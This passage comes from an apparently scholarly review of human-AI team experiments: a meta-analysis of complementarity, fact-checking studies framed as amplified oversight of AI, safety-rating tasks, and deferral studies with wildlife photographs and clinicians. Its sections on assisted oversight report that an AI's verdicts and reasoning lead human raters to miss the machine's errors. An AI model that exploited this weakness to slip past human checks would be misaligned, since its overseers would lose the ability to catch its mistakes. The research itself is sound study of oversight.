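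To test for complementarity, which they call synergy, Vaccaro and colleagues compared the team with whichever of the person and the machine did better on average. The average team did somewhat worse than its better member (pooled g = −0.23, 95% CI −0.39 to −0.07), so it did not achieve complementarity. It did achieve augmentation, because it did better than people working alone (g = 0.64, CI 0.53 to 0.74).

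The negative result is fairly robust. The estimate stayed between −0.28 and −0.19 when any single effect, experiment or paper was left out. It also showed no sign of publication bias, which in any case would probably favour studies in which teams did well. The augmentation estimate of 0.64 is less robust and probably too high. Less precise studies reported larger gains over the unaided person, a pattern that appears when studies without a gain stay unpublished, and Vaccaro and colleagues did not correct for this.

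Their choice of baseline, the higher of the person's and the machine's scores, also makes teams look slightly worse than they are. Suppose the person, the machine and the team are all equally good, and 30 people take the test alone with a standard deviation of 10 points. Their average score will typically miss its true value by about 1.8 points. Taking the higher of the two scores keeps more of the upward errors than the downward ones, so the baseline will be about 0.7 points too high on average. This gives the team a g of −0.07 even though it is as good as either member. The bias shrinks when one member is clearly better, so it can't account for most of the −0.23.

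A bigger problem is that the average synergy effect describes few of the teams, because some gained a lot and others lost a lot. Vaccaro and colleagues estimate that 97.7% of the variation in these effects reflects real differences rather than sampling error.

### Which teams gained

About 85% of the effects came from decision tasks, in which people chose from a fixed set of options, and g for these tasks was −0.27. For creation tasks, such as writing a text or making an image, g was 0.19, with an interval from −0.09 to 0.48. The difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant, but the interval for creation tasks includes zero, so the data don't show that teams achieved complementarity in them. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creating something often combines an idea, which the person can supply, with routine work that the machine can do at least as well.

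The result for creation tasks is based on only 34 effects, all from experiments published by June 2023. Language models have since become much better at writing complete texts and programs on their own. If they now outperform the people in such experiments, people working with a model may do worse on these tasks than the model alone.

That group was large. When the machine alone was better than the person alone, g for synergy was −0.54. When the person was better, it was 0.46. Vaccaro and colleagues think that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust their own opinion. They illustrate this with a study that used the same experimental design and equally accurate machines on different tasks:

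| Task | Person alone | Machine alone | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

The bird team must have used the machine selectively, because a person who is right 81% of the time would become less accurate by randomly copying a machine that is right 73% of the time. The hotel team could have reached its 69% without this skill, by copying the machine on a random 78% of the reviews. These results fit the explanation, but two tasks are too few to establish it.

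However, part of the split comes from the baseline. The hotel team improved on the unaided person by 14 points and the bird team by only 9. The pooled results show the same pattern. When the person is the better member, synergy and augmentation are the same comparison, so the gain over the unaided person was about 0.46, compared with 0.74 when the machine was better. Advice from a better machine helped people more, but they still performed worse than the machine alone. A court that must have a judge decide may prefer the teams that failed to achieve synergy, because they improved more on the unaided person.

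Showing an explanation or the machine's confidence made no significant difference to the team's result, and neither did the type of participant. In more than 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision after getting the machine's input. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task to the person and the machine in advance. Their effect size (g) was 0.22, with an interval from −0.42 to 0.87, which is too wide to tell whether dividing the task this way works better.

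### What average accuracy leaves out

According to the referee reports in Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information*, the first version of Vaccaro and colleagues' study covered 25 papers, proposed a ratio of average scores as a test of human-AI systems, and added new experiments in which people wrote web-page code with GPT-3. One referee objected to a review of a single year's papers. Another found the GPT-3 experiments poorly connected to the rest and advised cutting them. Vaccaro and colleagues dropped the ratio and the experiments, and tripled the number of papers.

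A third referee made the more basic objection that people supervise machines in medicine and the courts largely because of rare, disastrous errors, which barely affect an average score. Suppose a machine makes ordinary errors in 5% of cases and disastrous ones in 0.1%, and a disaster is as bad as 200 ordinary errors. With a human supervisor, ordinary errors rise to 8% and disasters fall to 0.02%. Accuracy drops from 94.9% to 92.0%, so by the usual measure the team does worse than the machine alone. But the total harm per 100 cases, counted in ordinary errors, drops from 25 to 12.

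Vaccaro and colleagues replied by reporting augmentation alongside synergy and by recommending measures that weigh errors by how much harm they do. Neither change answers the objection for the experiments they pooled. If a disastrous error occurs once in 1,000 cases, an experiment with 500 cases would contain an average of 0.5 such errors, and some of these experiments had as few as 15 images. To measure how well people catch these errors, researchers would have to add more of them to the test, which would change how often the advice is wrong.

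The small number of cases also weakens the comparison between person and machine. On 15 images, the score of a machine with a true accuracy of 80% has a standard error of about 10 percentage points, so the choice of images can decide whether the person or the machine appears better. The pooled analysis weighted each effect by its variation between participants but did not account for how few images they saw.

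The word "augmentation" also comes from this exchange. Vaccaro and colleagues had used "weak synergy" for a team that outperformed one of its members but not both. A referee pointed out that people also do better with a search engine or a word processor than without one, and that synergy implies a benefit to both sides.

### Explanations

Explanations made no difference, which is surprising because many researchers had expected them to help people recognise bad advice. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* suggests why they often don't. It points out that earlier experiments with encouraging results had used machines that were far more accurate than the people. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% with the machine, which was right 87.0% of the time by itself. In such a test, explanations that persuade people to agree with the machine more often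 will raise accuracy even if they don't help people tell which recommendations are wrong.

They therefore chose cases on which the machine was about as accurate as the average person. Their 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beer or books were positive or negative, or answered logic questions from the American law-school admission test. Some participants saw only the recommendation and the machine's confidence, while others also saw an explanation. The explanations were coloured highlights on the words that most influenced the prediction for the reviews, and short written arguments for an answer for the logic questions. In some conditions, human experts supplied the explanations.

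Teams achieved complementarity in every condition, but explanations did not significantly improve team performance over displaying the machine's confidence alone. Explanations tended to make people more accurate when the machine was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

An explanation can mislead people when the machine is wrong. Suppose a beer review opens with praise but ends with harsh criticism, and the machine wrongly predicts that it is positive and highlights the opening. A hurried reader may stop there. Highlighting the evidence for both answers reduced this effect in the pilot study, but highlighting evidence for only the predicted answer still gave better accuracy overall. The researchers then tried an adaptive display that explained only the predicted answer when the machine was confident and both answers when it was not. This display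 appeared to shift people's agreement in the right direction but did not significantly improve accuracy.

This experiment matched the machine's accuracy to the person's, which is unusual and makes complementarity most likely. Many experiments in the pooled analysis used a machine that was much more accurate than the person, so the negative average there is compatible with the complementarity found here.

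### Checking facts with a machine's help

If people can't tell good recommendations from bad ones, a designer could show them only the material behind the recommendation. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a Google DeepMind study of *amplified oversight*, which means using AI to help people supervise AI systems, including systems that are better than they are at the task. People judged whether each of 1,918 sentences, taken from answers that Google's Gemini had given to real users, was accurate. The study treated the majority opinion of three raters with special training in fact-checking as the correct answer.

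The machine was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that the researchers had trained to check facts. It split a sentence into separate claims, searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence, discarded badly formatted answers, and took the most common verdict. Its confidence was the share of the remaining runs that agreed with this verdict.

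Individual crowdworkers were right 75.1% of the time, and the machine 87.7%. A majority vote among the workers who rated each sentence was more accurate than individuals but less accurate than the machine (the paper gives both 80.6% and 84.7% for it). On the 280 sentences where the machine's confidence was 0.62 or lower, the majority vote was right 71.3% of the time and the machine only 60.5%. Using the majority vote on those sentences and the machine's answer on the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The gain over the machine alone was only 1.6 points because the vote's 11-point advantage applied to just 15% of the sentences.

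Jain and colleagues chose the threshold of 0.62 because it worked well on these same sentences, which makes 89.3% somewhat optimistic. But many other thresholds also beat the machine alone, so the advantage didn't depend on using exactly 0.62.

They then tested whether assistance could help people on the low-confidence sentences, where the machine was less accurate than people. They split crowdworkers into ten groups of about 72. One group worked unaided, and each of the others saw a different selection of the machine's output. The table gives average individual accuracy for three of the groups. The 45% is calculated from the other figures in its row and the machine's accuracy.

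| What people saw | All 280 sentences | Machine's verdict right | Machine's verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, with reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

Seeing the machine's reasoning and verdict made people much more accurate when the machine was right and much less accurate when it was wrong. Quotations without a verdict helped less when the machine was right, but did no harm when it was wrong. A web page can contain the answer even when the machine has drawn the wrong conclusion from it, and someone who sees only the page can still find that answer. Reading the quotations took people longer than working unaided.

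The selection of quotations seems to matter, because people who saw only the search results did no better than the unaided group. In the debate condition, people saw one complete argument that the sentence was accurate and another that it was inaccurate. Their accuracy was 64.9%, slightly below the unaided group's, although the difference could have been due to chance. This display contained twice as much text as the next longest, and Jain and colleagues suspect that people ignored it. They also had not trained the machine to argue both sides, so the result is weak evidence about how better versions of debate would perform.

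The advantage of quotations is less certain than it appears in the table. Of the nine displays, only quotations produced a significant improvement over the unaided group (p = 0.023). If none of the displays had an effect and the comparisons were independent, at least one would have a p-value that low by chance about 19% of the time. Quotations also did not differ significantly from several other displays. The evidence that verdicts mislead people is much stronger. When people saw the quotations, reasoning and verdicts together, the drop in their accuracy on cases the machine got wrong had a p-value below 0.001.

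Jain and colleagues repeated the quotation experiment with more people to get enough ratings for a majority vote. Combining their votes with the machine's verdicts on the other sentences gave an accuracy of 91.3%, two points higher than with unaided votes. But this experiment was open to people who had taken part before, and no unaided group worked at the same time. In a later round, when unaided and assisted people had similar practice, accuracy was 90.3% with unaided votes and 90.5% with votes aided by quotations. Much of the two-point gain may therefore have come from practice.

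### Other tasks and newer models

Fact-checking suits this kind of help because the evidence is usually on some web page. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested a stronger model, GPT-5-mini, on a wider range of tasks, including reading long texts, answering graduate-level science questions, checking facts and detecting deception. On the 952 test questions where they combined human and machine answers, the majority vote of lay participants was right 49.9% of the time and the model 68.9%. The best rule for choosing between the two answers was right 69.3% of the time, or on about four more questions than the model alone. The researchers say their study was far too small to detect such an effect reliably.

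Participants answered the questions on which the model was least confident, after seeing its two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. On the 122 of these questions used for testing, individual accuracy rose from 28.4% without help to 38.3% with it, compared with 37.7% for the model alone. The difference between aided people and the model is less than one question. The gain over unaided people is more convincing, and it was larger where the model's own answer was right (17.4 points) than where it was wrong (5.3 points, which could be chance).

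Xu and colleagues interpret this difference as evidence of over-reliance. The evidence is weak, because people did not become less accurate when the model was wrong, and a partner's help is naturally more useful when the partner knows the answer. Their observations of individual cases are better evidence. People tended to settle on the first suggestion even when the second was correct, and on tedious questions some used a suggestion as a shortcut instead of checking it. Suggestions helped most when they made checking easier, for example by giving people a specific hypothesis to check against a long text.

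Another form of assistance split each question into about nine smaller ones. The model answered those it was sure of, left the rest to the person, and then combined the answers. Accuracy rose by 25 points on questions about long texts and by 10 on fact-checking, but fell by almost 42 on graduate-level science. These figures are imprecise because they come from very small groups of questions. Accuracy on deception did not change, because the subquestions did not address it. Given a conversation about gardening in which an AI might be behaving suspiciously, the model produced subquestions about gardening and none about whether the AI was deceiving anyone.

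In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) revised both methods and tested them on a larger scale, with 3,957 questions and 416 raters. Many of the questions concerned AI safety, such as whether an AI agent's plan was dangerous or whether a model was lying. Three unaided raters voting together were right on 62.5% of the questions, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet on 65.3%. The raters were right and Sonnet was wrong on 12.7% of all questions, so a team of raters and Sonnet could have done much better than either alone.

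Assistance removed much of this potential. Raters who saw Sonnet's three best answers scored 61.7% overall, about the same as unaided raters. But on the questions Sonnet got wrong, their accuracy was 20.6%, compared with 36.7% for unaided raters. Subquestions prepared by Gemini raised overall accuracy to 64.5% but lowered accuracy on the questions Gemini got wrong from 36.2% to 21.8%. Assisted raters missed many errors they would otherwise have caught, even though the assistance would seem harmless or mildly useful from the overall scores alone.

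Shi and colleagues showed the three answers in random order, without Sonnet's ranking or confidence, to prevent people from deferring to Sonnet's top answer, but this didn't work. When the top answer was wrong but another on the list was right, raters who picked from the list chose the right one only 11% of the time in a test of lie detection and 16% in a test about values and emotional understanding. Choosing at random would have been right a third of the time. Since people could not see which answer Sonnet preferred, they must have found the same wrong answer plausible themselves, or found Sonnet's reasons for it more convincing.

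The method based on subquestions often left raters with little to do. On questions about cultural knowledge, Gemini had already filled in 96% of the answers, so raters mostly reviewed those answers.

Results varied widely between tasks. Both methods improved accuracy by more than 30 points on questions about bias and fairness, where the models correctly answered many questions that people got wrong. On factual questions, Sonnet's three answers lowered accuracy by 26.3 points. Sonnet wrote these answers without a search engine, while Jain and colleagues' quotations came from the web. This probably explains some of the difference between the studies, since Sonnet's answers gave people no evidence to check.

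Shi and colleagues warn that their comparisons between assisted and unassisted raters are observational and don't identify the causal effect of assistance. Differences between the groups could account for part of the changes. Still, the drop on cases the machine got wrong appears with two different models and methods, and resembles what Jain and colleagues found with separate groups when people saw the machine's verdicts.

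### How often the machine is wrong

These results show why one display can be useful in one experiment and harmful in another. Let p be the share of cases on which the machine is right. If assistance raises people's accuracy by a points on those cases and lowers it by b points on the others, the overall change is

p·a − (1 − p)·b.

It is positive if p is greater than b / (a + b). Applying this to the published results gives the machine's accuracy at which each form of assistance breaks even:

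| Assistance | Change when machine is right | Change when machine is wrong | Break-even accuracy of machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotations (Jain and colleagues) | +8.0 | +2.5 | none, helps on both |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdicts (Jain and colleagues) | +14.7 | −16.5 | 53% |
| Two answers (Xu and colleagues) | +17.4 | +5.3 | none, helps on both |
| Three answers (Shi and colleagues) | +7.3 | −16.1 | 69% |
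| Subquestions (Shi and colleagues) | +11.5 | −14.4 | 56% |

In the rows for quotations and for two answers, the small gains on the machine's errors were not statistically significant, so "helps on both" may mean "does no harm". Sonnet's accuracy of 65.3% was below the break-even point for three answers, and overall accuracy fell slightly. Gemini's accuracy was above the break-even point for subquestions, and overall accuracy rose.

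By the same arithmetic, which of two displays helps more can depend on how often the machine is right. On Jain and colleagues' low-confidence sentences, where the machine was right 60.5% of the time, quotations alone gained 6 points and the fuller display about 2.5. The fuller display would gain more if the machine were right more than about 74% of the time. If the changes in the table held for all 1,918 sentences, where the machine was right 87.7% of the time, quotations would gain about 7 points and the fuller display about 11. The changes probably don't hold exactly, because the other sentences are easier, but some of the more explicit displays did do better than quotations where the machine was more confident.

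Even an 11-point gain would bring individual workers to only about 86%, still below the machine. A company that required a person to make every decision might reasonably choose the fuller display. One that could let the machine decide the easy sentences should probably show people only the quotations for the rest.

An experimenter who adds machine errors to a test, or selects cases to match the machine's accuracy to the person's, changes the overall result even if people respond to each case exactly as they would at work. The experimenter can easily correct this by calculating people's accuracy separately for cases where the machine is right and cases where it is wrong, then weighting the two figures by how often each kind of case occurs in practice.

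The correction fails if the number of errors also changes how people respond. Someone who notices several bad recommendations within an hour has good reason to become suspicious, while a radiologist whose machine is wrong in one case in fifty may have stopped checking its recommendations. The experiment would then underestimate how often she follows the machine's errors. Warnings on the screen may have a similar effect. Jain and colleagues told people repeatedly that the assistant could be misleading, and many still followed its wrong verdicts.

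### What a single session can establish

When researchers randomly assign people to displays, a difference in accuracy beyond chance can be attributed to the display. The experiments in which verdicts lowered accuracy on the machine's errors are therefore evidence against one part of the fixed-human assumption, that a recommendation doesn't affect the person. Quotations and verdicts from the same machine also produced different judgements in these experiments, so the effect depends on what s contains, and a model that records only whether a person had assistance can't represent that.

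An average effect doesn't show how people reached their decisions. Someone who follows a wrong recommendation may have trusted the machine too much, or may have reasonably relied on it because she knew little herself. She may also have counted the same evidence twice, as Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists do. These explanations call for different remedies, and an experiment can separate them only by varying people's own information as well as the display.

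A common worry is that crowdworkers follow the machine because they have little reason to think. Jain and colleagues tested this by repeating three of their conditions with a bonus, which doubled the hourly pay of people who rated at least six sentences and got at least 80% right. The bonus hardly changed accuracy on the low-confidence sentences, which went from 67.3% to 68.9% for unaided people and from 73.3% to 72.4% for people shown quotations. Unaided accuracy did improve on the sentences the machine got wrong, from about 61% to 67%.

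The bonus did not stop people from following wrong verdicts. Both groups were paid for accuracy, but those who saw the machine's quotations, reasoning and verdicts still did significantly worse on the cases it got wrong than those who saw none of these. Earlier work had found that higher stakes reduce over-reliance, and a larger or differently designed reward might have reduced it here. People may also have been trying already, and a wrong verdict may be hard to recognise when it comes with reasons and sources.

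Among people who could earn the bonus, the advantage of quotations over unaided work was also smaller, at 3.5 points instead of 6, and no longer significant. The researchers ran the assisted bonus groups a week after the unaided one, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that a display tested on casual workers may help motivated ones less. Results from lay participants may also not apply to experts. Xu and colleagues point out that experts might have done much better on their study's graduate-level questions, where unaided individuals were right only 38.3% of the time.

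Accuracy also doesn't measure how long people take. Every form of assistance that Jain and colleagues tested made people slower. An employer with a fixed number of paid hours could drop the assistance and use the time saved to collect more unaided opinions on each sentence, and a majority vote was clearly more accurate than a single opinion. A fair test would compare assisted and unaided work for the same number of hours. Shi and colleagues found that large increases in working time did not consistently make people more accurate.

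## Experiments in which the machine hands a case to a person

A deferral system need not show a recommendation, but a person may still judge a case differently because the machine passed it to her. Few researchers have tested this with live participants, and their results conflict.

### Wildlife photographs

Bondi and colleagues used photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti. The task is to say whether a photograph contains an animal. About seven in ten are empty, often because wind or heat set off the camera. The machine gives each photograph a score between 0 and 1, and the rejector defers any photograph whose score lies between two thresholds. The researchers tried many pairs of thresholds on photographs that volunteers had already labelled, and chose a pair that defers about 1% of photographs. They estimated that this would cut a month's human work from 302 hours to three.

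They then recruited 198 people online and asked each of them to judge 80 deferred photographs. The screen could announce that the machine had deferred, show the machine's prediction, do both or do neither. Each participant judged 20 photographs under each of these four conditions. Their average accuracy is below, with the right-hand column calculated from other averages in the paper:

| | Prediction hidden | Prediction shown |
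|---|---|---|
| Deferral not announced | 58.4% | about 57% |
| Deferral announced | 61.9% | about 59% |

The machine was right on half of the photographs, because the researchers had picked equal numbers of its correct and incorrect answers. Telling people that the machine had deferred raised their accuracy by 3 points, and showing them its prediction lowered it by 2.4. Both effects were statistically significant, and each is averaged over whether the other message was shown. Bondi and colleagues suspect that the deferral notice made people expect a difficult photograph and concentrate harder. This is a guess, because they did not analyse how long people took.

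The machine's prediction was right half the time, but showing it without the notice lowered accuracy more on the photographs the machine got wrong (8.7 points) than it raised accuracy on those the machine got right (5.1 points). Bondi and colleagues explain this by how often people already agreed with the machine. With neither message, participants were right on about 66% of the photographs that the machine got right, so the prediction could improve only the other 34% of their answers. On the photographs that the machine got wrong, they were right about 51% of the time, and the prediction could make all of those answers wrong. It changed a similar share of the answers it could change in both cases, about 15% and 17%. The larger loss therefore doesn't necessarily mean that people were more gullible when the machine was wrong, since it can be explained by their tendency to make the same mistakes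 as the machine.

Telling people that the machine had deferred a case to them seems to have protected them from its wrong predictions. Their accuracy on cases the machine got wrong fell below chance, to 41.9%, only when they saw its prediction without being told about the deferral. It averaged 50.6% in the other three conditions.

The harm from showing predictions also depends on how the researchers chose the photographs. Across all 1,297 deferred photographs in the test data, the machine was right 57.7% of the time. At that rate, the same two changes would lower people's accuracy by 0.7 points instead of 1.8.

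### Volunteers' records and live answers

The researchers set the thresholds using labels from volunteers who had been right 96.1% of the time, far above the 58% to 62% in the experiment. Most of that gap is not evidence for or against the fixed-human assumption. The 96.1% covers photographs of every kind, while the participants judged only those the machine was unsure about. The participants were also paid recruits, and the volunteers had labelled some photographs in sets of three, which probably made a moving animal easier to spot. Testing the assumption with these records would require the volunteers' accuracy on the same 80 photographs, which Bondi and colleagues do not report.

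The gap does affect whether deferral is worthwhile. The system defers only 1% of photographs, and the machine is right on 57.7% of those, so even people who made no mistakes could raise overall accuracy by only about 0.4 percentage points. If people are right on about 60% of the deferred photographs, as the experiment suggests for those who see neither message, the gain is about 0.02 points.

None of the four conditions shows how people work without a machine, so the experiment can't show whether the system made them better or worse. Everyone had read about the AI and its deferrals and had practised on ten examples with its help. In the main task they saw the notice on half of the photographs, and nobody told them that the machine had deferred on the rest too. They may have taken a missing notice as a sign that a photograph was easy. If so, some of the 3.5-point advantage of the notice alone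 came from people taking less care without it. Their behaviour would still depend on what the machine displayed, which contradicts the fixed-human assumption.

The size of the effect is also less certain than the p-values (below 0.001) suggest. Each participant saw one of four random assignments of photographs to conditions, and some photographs are much harder than others. If the share of people who judge a photograph correctly has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, chance would typically make the photographs in one condition about 3 points harder than those in another. The published test accounts for differences between participants but apparently not for differences between photographs. Two experts on the Serengeti photographs took the same survey and both did better with the notice, which is encouraging but very little evidence.

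### Withholding part of a diagnosis

Jabbour and colleagues compared deferral with the decisions clinicians made before any machine was involved. They gave 259 clinicians in nine US states descriptions of nine patients with acute breathing failure, drawn from 45 real cases. For each patient, the clinicians decided whether to give antibiotics for pneumonia, diuretics for heart failure and steroids for chronic lung disease.

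The clinicians handled their first three patients alone. For the other six, they had a tool that scored each of the three conditions from 0 to 100. The researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see every score. For the other 134, the tool replaced the scores most likely to mislead with a message that the model deferred to the clinician. In this design, the clinician decides every case and the system controls only what she sees. *Should I stay or should I show?* (2026) treats this as a different problem from choosing whether the clinician or the system decides.

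Jabbour and colleagues used the known diagnoses to choose which of the tool's predictions to withhold. They withheld 28 of the 135, of which only about 10% were correct, compared with 91% of the remaining 107. This let them study how clinicians react to a deferral without the complication of a rejector that makes many mistakes. But no hospital could withhold predictions this accurately, because it would already need to know the diagnoses.

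The table shows the clinicians' decisions on the 28 conditions for which the tool was nearly always wrong. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference from working alone.

| | Alone | Wrong scores shown | Scores withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50%* | 55% |
| Treatment missed when needed | 31% | 41%* | 42%* |
| Treatment given when not needed | 40% | 55%* | 41% |

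Wrong scores made clinicians less accurate, leading them to give more unnecessary treatments and miss more necessary ones. When the system withheld those scores, unnecessary treatments returned to about their usual rate, but clinicians missed as many treatments as when they saw the wrong scores. A developer working from records of unaided decisions would have forecast a missed-treatment rate of 31%, but the actual rate was 42%. Jabbour and colleagues point out that a missed treatment may harm these patients more than an unnecessary one.

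The evidence on overall accuracy is weaker. The fall from 62% to 55% was not statistically significant, and the researchers compared each group only with unaided work, so they did not establish that withholding wrong scores (55%) is better than showing them (50%). They also estimated each row with a separate statistical model, and the rows are slightly inconsistent, since error rates of 42% and 41% imply an accuracy of about 58%, not 55%.

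The study's primary outcome, fixed before data collection, was the accuracy of diagnoses, not treatments. Clinicians were 63% accurate when working alone, 53% when shown wrong scores and 62% when the scores were withheld, so withholding the scores restored almost all of the lost accuracy. With scores withheld, clinicians missed more diagnoses than when working alone (46% compared with 39%) and made fewer false ones (21% compared with 28%), but neither difference was significant. This study's best evidence against the fixed-human assumption therefore comes from a secondary outcome.

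Another weakness is that every clinician worked alone first and with the tool afterwards, so tiredness or familiarity with the survey could have affected the comparison. Missed treatments rose by almost the same amount in both groups, as would happen if clinicians treated less readily as the survey went on. However, the wrong scores are an obvious cause of the rise in one group, so the similarity may be a coincidence. A third group that worked without the tool throughout would have helped to settle this.

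Jabbour and colleagues also discovered after collecting the data that the survey had mistakenly shown some clinicians the same patient twice, first without the tool and later with it. They repeated the analysis without the second appearances and found no effect on the results, so they kept all the answers, which was probably harmless. They had separately excluded 13 people who finished unusually quickly at an odd hour and did not respond when asked to verify their medical training.

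Despite the extra missed treatments, the clinicians and the tool still made a good team. The researchers' figures for the 28 withheld and 107 other predictions can be combined in proportion to their number:

| | 28 mostly wrong predictions | 107 mostly right predictions | All 135 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians alone | 62% | 76% | about 73% |
| Tool alone | 10% | 91% | about 74% |
| Clinicians who saw every score | 50% | 81% | about 75% |
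| Clinicians with wrong scores withheld | 55% | 83% | about 77% |

When some of the tool's scores were withheld, clinicians and the tool together did better than either alone. If clinicians had kept their unaided 62% on the conditions where scores were withheld, the team would have reached about 79%. But the result depends on near-perfect withholding, and a realistic system would hide more useful scores and show more harmful ones.

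### When nobody mentions the handover

*Human-AI Collaboration* (Hemmer, Westphal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether it matters if people know that the machine is handing them cases. The experiment used distorted photographs of sixteen classes of everyday things, such as bears and boats. The system estimated separately how likely the machine and a person were to classify each photograph correctly, and handed it to the person when the person's chance was higher.

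The 196 participants each classified 20 photographs. One group knew that a machine had passed them the photographs, and a second group judged photographs from the same deferred set without knowing this. Neither group saw a prediction for those photographs. A third group classified photographs drawn at random from the whole test set.

| | Accuracy | Satisfaction (1 to 5) | Confidence in own ability (1 to 7) |
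|---|---|---|---|
| Deferred photographs, handover announced | 84.5% | 3.65 | 5.29 |
| Deferred photographs, handover hidden | 83.7% | 3.62 | 5.37 |
| Random photographs | 67.1% | 3.35 | 4.63 |

Only the first two rows test the fixed-human assumption, because those groups judged the same kind of photograph. Their accuracy differed by 0.8 points, which was far from significant (p = 0.93). But with only about 65 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −3 to +5 points, so the experiment can't rule out the 3.5-point gain that the notice produced in the Serengeti study.

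The 17-point advantage over the third group comes largely, and perhaps entirely, from the choice of photographs, because the system was built to give people the ones they could recognise. Hemmer and colleagues conclude that delegation raised people's confidence in their ability, and that this confidence improved their performance and satisfaction. But they measured confidence after the task, and people who have just recognised most of the photographs will naturally feel more capable. A group working on the same easy photographs with no machine involved would probably have been just as satisfied. The hidden-handover group was practically in that position, and its members were just as satisfied.

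When people classified the deferred photographs and the machine classified the rest, the team was right 80.0% of the time. The machine alone was right on 75.8% of the test set, so this is a case of complementarity with live human answers. Judging by these figures, the system deferred about 17% of the photographs. The machine would have been right on only 60% of those, so if knowing about the handover had made people less accurate, their accuracy could have fallen by up to 24 points before the team did worse than the machine alone.

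*Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration* (Fügener, Grahl and colleagues, 2019) reports a larger gain, but its experiment does not test the assumption. People alone classified 71.7% of 100 photographs correctly and the machine alone 77.0%, while a team in which the machine delegated to people reached 87.0%. The 146 people in that team classified all 100 photographs under the same conditions as those working alone, and the researchers worked out afterwards which photographs the machine would have delegated. The 87.0% is therefore a simulated result, which assumes that people would give the same answers if they saw only the delegated photographs. In another condition, people chose which photographs to hand to the machine. They reached only 74.0%, mainly because they could not tell which difficult photographs they were getting wrong.

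Recent work with language models has not filled the gap. In the subquestion method that Shi and colleagues tested, the model can defer part of a case to a person, but in 86.5% of the sessions on cultural knowledge it left no subquestion for the person to take over.

### A different mix of cases

A machine's choice of cases can affect people's answers even if they never learn that a machine made the choice. In *Too Much of the Same* (2026), a user study of learning to defer, people were less accurate on whichever class made up the majority of their assigned cases. An unbalanced mix can arise easily, because imbalance in the training data affected which cases the machine deferred under every training method the researchers tried.

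The study suggests that after a long run of identical answers, people are more likely to switch wrongly to another answer. The researchers call this a test-taker's effect, since a student who has ticked "B" six times in a row may start to doubt the seventh. For example, if a rejector sent a radiologist X-rays of which 80% showed pneumonia, she might become too reluctant to diagnose it. This explanation for the drop in accuracy comes from an exploratory analysis, so it is less secure than the drop itself.

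Hemmer and colleagues compared announced and hidden deferral, but they could not detect this effect because both groups judged photographs from the same deferred set. To measure it, researchers have to give people identical cases within different mixes. *Too Much of the Same* suggests telling people that deferred cases may be unevenly distributed, but this would be another message that could change how they judge.

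### Why a notice helped in one study and not in another

In the Serengeti study the notice made people more accurate, while the clinicians missed more treatments after a similar message. The two tasks differ in what a person can infer when the machine defers. A deferred photograph involves a single question, and the notice doesn't favour either answer. But a clinician who sees "the model defers" for pneumonia may also see a high score for heart failure on the same screen. Heart failure would explain the patient's breathlessness, so the clinician may look less hard for pneumonia. Jabbour and colleagues similarly suggest that conditions with a visible score come to mind more easily and therefore seem more likely.

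The researchers also suggest that clinicians read a deferral as a negative result. People are used to medical tests that flag a disease when they find it, so they take the lack of a flag as good news. To try to prevent this misunderstanding, the researchers required every clinician in the deferral group to select, before continuing, the statement that the tool might or might not believe the patient had the condition. This shows that clinicians could recognise the right definition, but they may not have applied it to each patient.

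If clinicians treat silence as a "no", they should miss more real cases and make fewer false diagnoses. Missed diagnoses did rise by 7 points and false ones fell by 7 points, though neither change was significant. The treatment results fit this prediction less well, because missed treatments rose by 11 points while unnecessary ones stayed the same. Treating silence as a "no" probably explains only part of the change.

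Motivation may matter too. The people judging wildlife photographs received a flat fee for a tedious task, so they could try harder when a notice suggested that a photograph was difficult. Clinicians may already have been paying close attention. They rated patients as slightly more difficult when the tool deferred than when they worked alone (1.27 compared with 1.17 on a four-point scale), so they too seem to have taken the message as a sign of difficulty, but this did not make them more accurate. Checking again may also help less with patients, since rereading a description may only confirm the doubt, whereas a second look at a photograph can reveal an animal on the horizon.

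Experience with decision-support tools might also change how people interpret a withheld score. When the system withheld scores, missed treatments rose from 30% to 43% among the 181 clinicians who had never used such a tool in practice, and from 35% to 37% among the 78 who had. Jabbour and colleagues did not test this difference, and the clinicians who had used a tool were also older and more often physicians, so something other than experience with the tools could explain it. The difference is still large enough to be worth testing, since a short period of training might remove most of the problem.

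The two studies may also disagree less than they seem to. Bondi and colleagues report accuracy but not how often people missed an animal or saw one that wasn't there, so the notice may have changed the balance of those errors as well. The clinicians' message was compared with work before the tool appeared, while the wildlife notice was compared with photographs on which people knew a machine was involved but saw no message. A study that gave clinicians a single condition to judge, with and without the message, would separate these explanations better than either experiment does.

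### How much error the assumption can tolerate

Given the results of all three main experiments, the fixed-human assumption is a usable approximation in some systems and dangerous in others, depending on how far the person outperforms the machine on the deferred cases. That margin was ten points in the earlier two-group example. In the experiment by Hemmer and colleagues it was 24 points, so an unnoticed effect of three or four points in either direction would hardly matter.

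With the Serengeti photographs, the benefit of deferral was only about two points for people who saw neither message. An effect as large as the one Bondi and colleagues measured could more than double that benefit, or eliminate it if the effect went the other way. A developer can't tell from old labels which way the effect would go, and her forecast of the benefit would be nearly useless even if the labels were accurate.

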